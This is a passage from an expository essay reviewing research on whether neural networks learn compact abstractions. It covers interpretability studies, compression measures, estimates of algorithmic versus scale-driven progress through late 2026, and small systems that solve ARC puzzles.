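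The original researchers found that Othello-GPT represents the board internally. Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the state of each square is easy to read if one looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Changing this internal board also changes the moves the network predicts. There are an enormous number of possible lists of up to 60 moves, and most of a list's details stop mattering once the position is known, so this looks like a good example of screening off detail. Krakauer and colleagues accept it as a possible case of emergence through compression, but they think the evidence that the network depends on its internal board is weak.

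*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the network's internals, concluded that the network probably calculates the board and the legal moves using many independent local rules. Neurons in three of the eight layers accurately detected about three-quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Each neuron responded to a group of patterns for one square. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which helps because the corners can't be legal moves at the start.

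Some of the rules are wrong on their own. One treats a line of discs as the opponent's whenever a player places a disc at one end and the neighbouring squares are occupied, even if some of those discs belong to the player. Later layers usually correct the mistake. The researchers could not rule out that a short algorithm exists alongside the heuristics, and they noted that the network may be so large for its task that it can perform it without learning one.

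Readers of the interim report raised the stronger objection that an algorithm can look like a bag of heuristics when it runs in parallel. A program for checking legal moves might consist of a few loops, but a processor running it performs a long series of local checks. If those checks all happen at once, the loops are no longer visible. Another reader noted that working out the board move by move can take up to 60 sequential steps, while the network has only eight layers. Approximate rules may therefore be close to the best that such a network can do.

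The number of separate checks is poor evidence about description length, because a short program could generate all 1,036 patterns from the rule about trapped lines. But as far as anyone has found, the network has only the patterns and not the program. A person who knows the rule can play on a 10 × 10 board immediately, whereas a network with separate detectors for each of 64 squares would have to learn new detectors. The network has a compact description of the position, but it seems to handle the rules by covering many cases separately.

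### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tests whether a network that predicts planetary motion discovers the law behind it. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance, and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

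The network's predicted forces did not follow Newton's law. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit them, they got a complicated and physically meaningless one, and different sets of solar systems gave different formulas. The team also tested networks trained on Othello, which tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. This suggests the networks had learned what they needed to predict the next move, not the full position.

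One weakness of the orbit test is that the network did not need to learn about forces to predict the orbits. A planet in a fixed orbit follows an ellipse, so a network can work out the ellipse from earlier positions and use it to predict later ones. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network that has not learned Newton's law may therefore still have learned a compact rule, though a less general one.

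The result is more damaging when the question is about transfer. Newton's law also covers falling objects and tides, while an ellipse is useful only for orbits. Training a network to predict positions does not favour the more general description unless the data include cases that the narrower one gets wrong.

### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that two networks can produce the same output with very different internal organisation. They compared small networks that each draw one picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they found most interesting and the site bred variations from them. They trained the others in the standard way to reproduce the same pictures almost exactly.

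Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw a skull, one evolved and one conventionally trained, by changing one parameter at a time. In the evolved network, some single parameters controlled meaningful features, such as how far the mouth was open, and the skull stayed symmetrical. In the conventionally trained network, similar changes usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's organisation "fractured" because the network represents one idea, such as the symmetry of the face, several times over in unconnected pieces, and "entangled" because a single parameter affects unrelated features.

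If large models are organised like this, good scores could hide serious weaknesses. A model might apply a concept correctly in one context and fail in another because it has two separate versions of the concept. New concepts might also be harder to learn, since changing one feature would disturb others.

The experiment does not establish that large models have this problem. Each conventionally trained network had to reproduce only one picture, so it gained nothing from a reusable representation of a mouth or of symmetry. The evolved networks descended from a long series of different pictures, and features that could vary usefully were more likely to survive. The difference between the networks may therefore be due more to their tasks than to the training method. A language model has to use the same concepts in many different texts, which should encourage it to share them. The number helix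 suggests that it sometimes does, though the many partial rules around the helix suggest that the sharing is incomplete.

### How much detail a model discards

Tracing circuits takes so much work that researchers can do it for only a few tasks. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) instead measures compression across whole language models, by how much detail about the input their internal representations keep. This quantity differs from both code length and description length. An accompanying essay, *i am, myself, a lossy compression* (Conklin, 2026), gives the example of vervet monkeys, whose alarm calls reduce their predators to three categories: eagle, snake and leopard. The calls leave out almost everything about the predator except what the other monkeys need to know to escape.

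The study used two quantities. *Complexity* is the information that a model's representations carry about the text it has read, and *expressivity* is the information they carry about the text that follows. Their ratio,

optimality = expressivity ÷ complexity,

approaches 1 when the model keeps only what helps it predict. The researchers could not do this for full passages, because most passages occur only once, so they used individual tokens and short sequences of up to four.

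A model with 7 billion parameters went through two phases in training. Its representations first gained information about the coming text, then slowly lost irrelevant information about the input. The second phase began as the loss was levelling off, so the model was still reorganising itself while the loss changed little. A 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but a 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase and then drifted slowly away from optimal compression.

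Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress late in training. But their main comparison includes only one model below that size, with 1 billion parameters, so the threshold could be anywhere between 1 and 7 billion. The result still matters for the dispute over scaling, because if smaller models can't discard irrelevant detail, then size is partly a means of compression.

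They also compared 47 open models with their average scores on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

| Property of the representations | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Information about which answers people prefer | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.52 is substantial but leaves most of the differences between models unexplained. Information about people's preferences was the best predictor, so the kind of information a model keeps seems to matter more than how efficiently it keeps it. Optimality did not predict instruction-following at all. Earlier work that Conklin and colleagues cite found that networks can generalise without a compression phase, so compression of this kind may accompany good performance without causing it.

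The measure also cannot distinguish a concept from a convenient grouping. Representations could score well by discarding irrelevant details of three-word phrases, without containing anything like a rule for addition. The study does show that large models routinely discard detail, which is necessary for conceptual compression but not sufficient.

### Human and model categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found that people's concepts of everyday categories are less compressed than a model's. Krakauer and colleagues' association of human intelligence with doing more with less might suggest the opposite. Shani, Soffer and colleagues used classic psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, including how typical each item was (a robin is a typical bird, but a penguin is not). They compared these judgements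 with the representations of the same words in more than 40 models.

The researchers first grouped each model's representations into clusters and measured how well these matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. Size made surprisingly little difference, and BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The models did much worse on typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. Most had a correlation below 0.2 with people's ratings.

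Shani and colleagues then scored each set of categories by adding two costs:

complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. It is 1 bit when eight animals are divided into two groups of four, and 3 bits when each animal has its own category. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category. The total is complexity plus distortion weighted by β, and a lower total means more efficient categories. The models' clusters always had lower totals than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep extra detail that makes their concepts more flexible.

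However, the test strongly favours the models. It measures distances between the models' own representations, and the clustering method works by making those distances small. Human categories would almost inevitably look less efficient by that standard, even if they were very efficient for people. The finding about typicality is more convincing because it compares the models with judgements that people made.

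Shani and colleagues also found no reliable link between their efficiency score and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.20). Because a lower efficiency score is better, this result points in the same direction as the correlation of 0.52 that Conklin and colleagues found, but it is weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how neatly a model groups about a thousand nouns, whereas Conklin and colleagues measured how well a model keeps the useful information in ordinary text.

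The idea that people do more with less is about how they explain things, so neither result contradicts it. A zoologist may know thousands of details about birds, including which species are atypical, and still explain most of those details with a few principles of evolution. Compressing the category "bird" more tightly would discard the differences between birds that those principles explain.

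## How much of recent progress came from scale

Looking inside a network can show what training produced, but not why the models of 2026 are so much better than those of 2019. Developers changed several things at once in those years. They trained with more compute and more text, chose the text more carefully, found better algorithms, and let models reason for longer before answering. More compute, more text and longer reasoning all count as scale. Better algorithms do not count as scale, and better-chosen text is hard to classify.

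### Measuring an efficiency gain

Researchers compare these contributions by converting them into training compute. If a new method reaches the same score as an old one with a quarter of the compute, its efficiency gain is 4. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model to score 60% on some test took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in 2024 but only 2.5 × 10²³ in 2025. A developer who uses 10²⁴ operations in 2025 then has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ in 2024 terms, and can expect the score that the older method would have reached with four times the compute.

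Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They warned that this probably understates progress because it leaves out new capabilities. For a task that the old method could not have done on any feasible budget, the ratio of old to new compute is too large to mean much.

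Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the rise in MMLU scores with compute across older GPT models to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimate implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

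### An early division of the credit

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a version of the Chinchilla law to results from more than 200 models published between 2012 and 2023. In this version, effective parameters and effective data also grow exponentially with the publication date. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023 this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grew by 10.3 orders of magnitude, 6 of which came from actual compute.

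Dividing up the fall in loss is harder, because the credit depends on the order of the changes. Suppose a model's loss is 1 nat above the floor, and ten times the compute and a tenfold efficiency gain each multiply that excess by 0.7. Whichever comes first lowers the loss by 0.30, and the other lowers it by 0.21. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each change's contribution over all possible orders, which gives 0.255 for each.

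Using this method, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and the rest to algorithms, depending on which models they compared. Scaling accounted for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and 93% of the improvement from an early transformer from 2018 to GPT-3.

These shares are uncertain. Developers adopted better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The model also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods in any given year. Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, now says this assumption could have severely distorted the estimated growth rate, possibly making it as much as nine times too fast. The study also counts gains from better data as gains from better algorithms, because its method can't separate the two.

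### Algorithms that need scale

An efficiency gain may also depend on the compute budget. Suppose a new architecture's excess loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.10), an old one's falls as C^(−0.08), and the two perform equally well at 10¹⁴ operations. The new architecture's efficiency gain is then (C/10¹⁴)^0.25, which is 10 at 10¹⁸ operations and 100 at 10²². The gain grows tenfold between those budgets with no further change to the architecture.

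In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed later improvements from a small transformer to see how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

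They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a loose loss target to 29-fold at a stricter one, so its loss fell more steeply with compute. The other improvements to the transformer left the slope almost unchanged. They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and moving from Kaplan's training recipe to Chinchilla's gave another 3.7-fold. Everything else they counted added only 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

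If that is right, much of the progress that earlier studies credited to a steady flow of inventions came from using a few inventions with ever larger compute budgets. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency gain seems to grow by 63% a year as budgets rise when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when they are compared with ordinary transformers.

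However, this is a long extrapolation. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget, so small changes in the fitted slopes would change the total considerably. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests another possible explanation, that algorithms favour large budgets because researchers developed them while budgets were growing. If budgets had been fixed, researchers might have looked for and found methods that work well at small scale.

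Even if algorithms accounted for a large share of recent progress, and someone could measure that share exactly, it would not support the compression explanation. The transformer and the Chinchilla recipe for dividing a compute budget were advances in human understanding, and neither is evidence about whether a trained network contains compact rules. The small transformer that grokked modular addition had the same architecture before and after it learned the rule. It learned the rule through further training, so a large share for compute would not be evidence against abstractions either.

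### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and algorithms by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped only as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

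The two gains overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, but changing both together produced a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over six years. The ranking also depends on the tests. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of ordinary web pages, probably because the benchmarks contained little that required such material. Patel and Han think careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. In their view, the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by preventing instability and memory shortages. A small experiment doesn't show that benefit as an efficiency gain.

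Estimates of the overall rate vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | Fit to text-prediction results, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets |
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | Small experiments with public recipes and text |
| Ho | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | Personal estimate that includes training after the first, text-prediction stage |

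Some estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, and its main method gives 6× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. Its headline figure is a weighted average across levels, but Ho lists the median from the same analysis as 16×.

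Ho doubts that algorithms alone could produce such rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not that different. He thinks most of the efficiency gain comes from better data, and cites *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) as the best case for this. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. This text covers more of the skills that people test, though varied examples of the same skill could also make a rule easier to learn.

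### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Some of the apparent efficiency gain from synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, comes from compute that researchers have counted elsewhere. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the model it copied, and took 3% of the compute to train. The apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also reduces the compute needed for an existing capability without raising the best level that anyone has reached. Patel and Han did not test how far synthetic data can extend a limited supply of human text.

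Reinforcement learning is even harder to assign to one category. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. This takes compute, and the attempts serve as new training data. It also depended on new algorithms, though Millidge calls it partly a data breakthrough, because reinforcement learning works only once a model can already solve some of the problems. It also teaches models to reason at length, which makes test-time compute more useful.

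Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an overview of the research group's work, describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. Ho estimates that they brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on further training of a smaller model. These findings don't show what the models learned, since rewarding correct answers can strengthen either a general method or a trick that works only on the practice problems.

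### Ord's case that compute buys little

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the returns to compute are poor. In Kaplan's 2020 results on text prediction, loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Ord accepts that progress has been impressive, but attributes it to how much room companies had to increase their spending. He compares such scaling to brute force and suggests that some other way of learning might scale far better, as the human mind seems to.

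The twentieth power makes the returns look worse than they are because it leaves out the loss floor. In the earlier Chinchilla example, a hundred times the compute cut the excess above the floor from 0.71 to 0.31 nats, so halving that excess would take about 50 times the compute, which is still a large increase but far less than a millionfold. Ord also writes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor without improving how it scales. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this for the refinements made since 2017, but not for the transformer itself.

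In October 2025 Ord extended the argument to reinforcement learning. He compared two OpenAI charts of scores for o1, its first reasoning model, on problems from a mathematics competition for strong school students. Using 100 times as much test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He also estimated that training o3, the next model, with ten times as much reinforcement learning helped about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

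By Ord's estimate, companies had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because it started so small. Once it accounts for a large part of that cost, another tenfold increase makes training nearly ten times as expensive. Companies would then depend mainly on longer reasoning, which they have to pay for each time somebody uses the model.

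The slopes are rough estimates because OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the charts. Crediting most of the gain to longer reasoning also raises the problem that Shapley values address: when two causes work together, the share credited to each depends on which is counted first. In Ord's account, a model learns through reinforcement learning to make good use of a chain of thought about 30 times longer, and neither the training nor the extra tokens would achieve as much alone. Longer reasoning is also not always brute force, since it may let a network apply a short rule step by step, as in the rule 54 experiments.

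### The trend through November 2026

If cheap scaling was ending in late 2025, one might have expected progress to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth in models' time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes about half the time. Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

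The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no slowdown so far. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, September 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first. Two months later, Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it by five points, which is about four months of progress at the usual rate.

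METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the pace of progress at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with the research.

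That finding concerns only the acceleration in progress. Training compute growing at its usual rate could still have produced much of the underlying improvement. The 80% figure is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Each company's models sped up once, to about twice their earlier rate of improvement. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first speed-up, so it would be odd if AI assistance had caused the second, which closely resembles it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks factors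 other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration, so both explanations could be partly right.

The trend counts against the forecast of an early slowdown, though the forecast covered the period up to 2027. It doesn't refute Ord's claim about returns per unit of compute, because companies can keep up the pace by spending more, finding better methods or allowing longer reasoning, and benchmark scores don't measure how much each answer cost.

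### Sutskever and the missing ingredient

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He called the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, in which it would need new ideas. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but generalises less well than a talented student who practises for 100.

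Sutskever accepted that evolution gave people a head start in abilities such as vision and movement, which Chollet's definition would count as priors. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he concluded that people probably have a better way of learning. Days after the interview he added that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements, though something important would still be missing. The rising index is consistent with that prediction, so it can't settle whether he is right.

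*The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) later made a similar argument. Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples, and thinks developers have instead greatly widened and improved the data. His experiments with Han fit this view, since better text contributed more than better recipes, but they measured savings in compute, not how many examples a model needs to learn something new. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. This also fits Patel's view, as it could reflect poor generalisation from benchmarks to unfamiliar work, but the work may just be harder than the benchmarks.

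People who expect the current approach to suffice can accept much of this but dispute how much it matters. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow rapid progress but probably not stop it. Patel and Han relay a related point from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that automated researchers could test ways of improving data much as people do now. If AI systems can produce and select training data cheaply enough, needing far more examples than a person does would add to the cost of progress without preventing it. Such progress would still depend on which tasks the training data covered, so it would be weakest on tasks that nobody had thought to collect data for.

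## Small systems built to find short descriptions

If lasting gains come from compact abstractions, a system that searches for them directly should need very little data. Researchers have tested this on Chollet's ARC puzzles, which give the solver only about three examples of each rule. The smallest systems learn from at most about a thousand puzzles, and some learn only from the puzzle they are solving.

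### Learning from a single puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe CompressARC, a network with about 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts with random parameters, trains them on that puzzle alone and produces an answer.

The aim is to find the shortest program that prints every grid in the puzzle, with any output allowed for the missing one. A program that stored the known grids cell by cell would be long, and there would be no reason to trust its output for the missing grid. A much shorter program has to use what the grids have in common, so it is more likely to fill in the missing grid by the puzzle's rule.

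Trying every possible program would take far too long. Liao and Gu therefore consider only programs that work in three steps:

1. Draw a set of random numbers, called z.
2. Pass z through a neural network, which gives every cell a probability for each colour.
3. Pick each cell's colour at random according to those probabilities.

Such a program prints the correct grids if its random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator) produce the right draws. An unlikely draw takes a longer seed, so the program gets shorter as the network makes the known grids more probable and as z needs less adjustment.

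Finding the actual seeds would take exponentially long, so CompressARC never writes the program out. It estimates how long the seeds would be and trains the network to reduce

loss = cost of specifying z + cost of correcting the known grids.

Each number in z starts as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training can change these to μ and σ, at a cost of

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

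A number left fully random adds nothing to the description length, while one held to 1 ± 0.1 adds 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. The second term of the loss, the reconstruction error, is the same code length that language models minimise. Liao and Gu found that weighting this term more heavily helped, so the loss only approximates the description length.

The loss excludes the missing grid, but the network still produces colour probabilities for it from the same z and parameters. After 2,000 training steps, sampling from those probabilities gives the answer. The system filters out occasional bad samples and submits two guesses.

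### Boxes and directions

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into boxes. The solver must leave the corner boxes black, colour the middle one magenta, and colour the other four according to which side they are on. After 50 training steps, CompressARC was copying the lines into its answer. By step 200 it was drawing blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, and by step 350 it was colouring most of the boxes correctly.

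Liao and Gu then looked at what remained in z, which consists of 18 tables of numbers. All but four had lost their information during training. Those four recorded the positions of the lines and which colour went with which direction. A person describing the puzzle would probably mention the same things, so the result is conceptual compression as well as a short code.

The loss favours a shared colour table because it takes fewer bits than storing the colours again for each grid. Suppose there are two solved examples, each with five boxes to colour and ten colours to choose from. Storing each example's colours separately takes about 33 bits in total, whereas one table for both takes about 17. Unlike separate lists, the shared table also determines the colours in the missing grid.

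The search doesn't always succeed. In some repeats of this experiment, one of the four necessary tables also lost its information, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the right answer. The grokking networks had similar trouble with one short formula.

### How much of the answer was built in

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the training puzzles. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest organisers' technical report, lists its hardware as a single consumer graphics card. ARC Prize gives its score on ARC-AGI-2 as about 4%.

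Coverage in the usual sense can't explain the 20%, because the network had seen no other puzzles. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has almost no experience but substantial priors. Its designers used the training puzzles to decide which operations to build in, which may partly explain why it does better on those puzzles. The network can shift a pattern by one cell, carry information along a row or diagonal, and compare colours or directions. It also treats a puzzle the same way if someone recolours, rotates or flips it, or changes the order of the examples.

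The loss also leaves out the network's parameters. At one byte each they would take about 600,000 bits, while eight of the largest grids written out cell by cell take only about 24,000. The symmetries make it hard to store a particular grid in the parameters, because the network treats all colours and examples alike unless z contains the difference, and the loss counts the information in z. Still, the total description is short only if the bits needed to describe the design are spread over many puzzles.

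Liao and Gu also trained a standard image network, a U-Net, on only the solved examples in each puzzle, and it solved 0.75% of the puzzles. This shows that training on one puzzle is not enough by itself. But the U-Net lacked both CompressARC's loss and its built-in operations, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The operations may matter a lot, since a brute-force search over rules, with no training, had scored 40% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

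CompressARC's mistakes fit the compression explanation better. In a puzzle that requires extending a pattern from the edge of the grid to the middle, it continued the pattern correctly for a short distance and then guessed. Its built-in operations work well only over short distances, so the error shows that it lacks an operation that works well over long ones. CompressARC thus shows the graceful degradation that Vahdati and colleagues associate with human abstraction.

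### Small networks that revise their answers

Two other small systems score higher by learning from many puzzles together. Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. It has two small networks, one that updates its results quickly and one that updates them slowly. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that HRM has 27 million parameters and scores 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1.

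In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the notes to update the answer, and repeats the cycle. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than several large language models of early 2025.

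TRM uses one small network repeatedly, so it can carry out many steps of calculation with few parameters. Its computation can therefore be described more briefly than that of an ordinary network with a separate layer for each step. However, TRM's loss doesn't reward a short description of each puzzle, while CompressARC's does.

HRM's two networks can't have been essential, because TRM did better without them. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to halving the number of layers and averaging the parameters over recent training steps, which reduces overfitting. More elaborate notes don't seem to help either. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a test in which splitting the notes into more parts lowered TRM's accuracy from 87.4% to 77.6%.

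Another experiment tested where HRM's knowledge comes from. HRM trained on the solved examples from both the training and evaluation puzzles, but not on the answers it would have to produce. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect, ARC Prize trained the model only on the solved examples from the evaluation puzzles. According to Liao and Gu, it still scored 31%, compared with 40.3% for the full system.

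HRM therefore got most of its score without transferring general concepts from one set of puzzles to another. It adjusted its parameters to the examples in the puzzles it had to solve, which is called test-time training. CompressARC does the same, one puzzle at a time. HRM trained on all the evaluation puzzles together, so it could still have learned concepts that several of them share, and the ablation doesn't rule this out. But the ablation does make HRM weak evidence that a small network can apply abstractions to puzzles it hasn't trained on.

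Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, matched these scores with an even simpler method. He converted the grids to text-like sequences and trained a small transformer from scratch on the training and evaluation puzzles, again with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle had its own learned list of numbers, which identified it to the shared network. The whole run took an hour and a half on one graphics card. CompressARC would need more than 130 hours to process the 400 evaluation puzzles one at a time, though on a slower card.

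Vakde's transformer, which also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, has no revision loop like TRM's and no special operations like CompressARC's, except a way of marking each cell's position in the grids. A score of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore poor evidence for any particular mechanism. The arrangement resembles the earlier example of one program for ten moduli, where most of the program is shared and a small addition specifies the case. But Vakde chose ARC partly because, in his view, the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles. The test requires combining familiar concepts in new ways, without finding any new concepts.

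TRM and Vakde's transformer both scored much lower on the longer puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. A few shared concepts don't seem to be enough to solve them.

### Searching for programs without a network

AlexNot has no neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe it as an experiment in how far one can get without deep learning. AlexNot searches for programs that compress the puzzle's examples well, scoring each on its errors and its complexity. Its evolutionary search varies promising programs and keeps the better ones, guided by hand-built pattern detectors. It keeps a range of good programs instead of only the best one, which gives some protection against a rule that is short but wrong.

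AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, more than TRM or Vakde's transformer, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. A person can read every program it finds. However, anyone can inspect the public puzzles, so designers who choose pattern detectors by hand may end up with detectors that work better on those puzzles than on hidden ones.

Case and Danger also used the method to recover known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. The transformer trained on planetary orbits had failed at a similar task, but a system that searches among equations starts with the right form of answer, which the transformer would have had to discover. Case and Danger don't want a return to purely symbolic methods, and they argue that compression is not enough by itself.

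| System | What it learns from | What people built in | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The puzzle it is solving | Symmetries and grid operations | 20% | about 4% |
| TRM | About 1,000 puzzles | A loop for revising answers | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Training and evaluation puzzles | Grid positions | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | The puzzle it is solving | Pattern detectors and a program search | – | 13.33% |

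The systems that learn from one puzzle have the most built in by hand. One would expect this if a system needs a certain amount of relevant knowledge and can get it from either its designers or its data. These systems are efficient learners by Chollet's measure only if the designers' knowledge counts as a reasonable starting point, much as he counts a child's grasp of objects and numbers.

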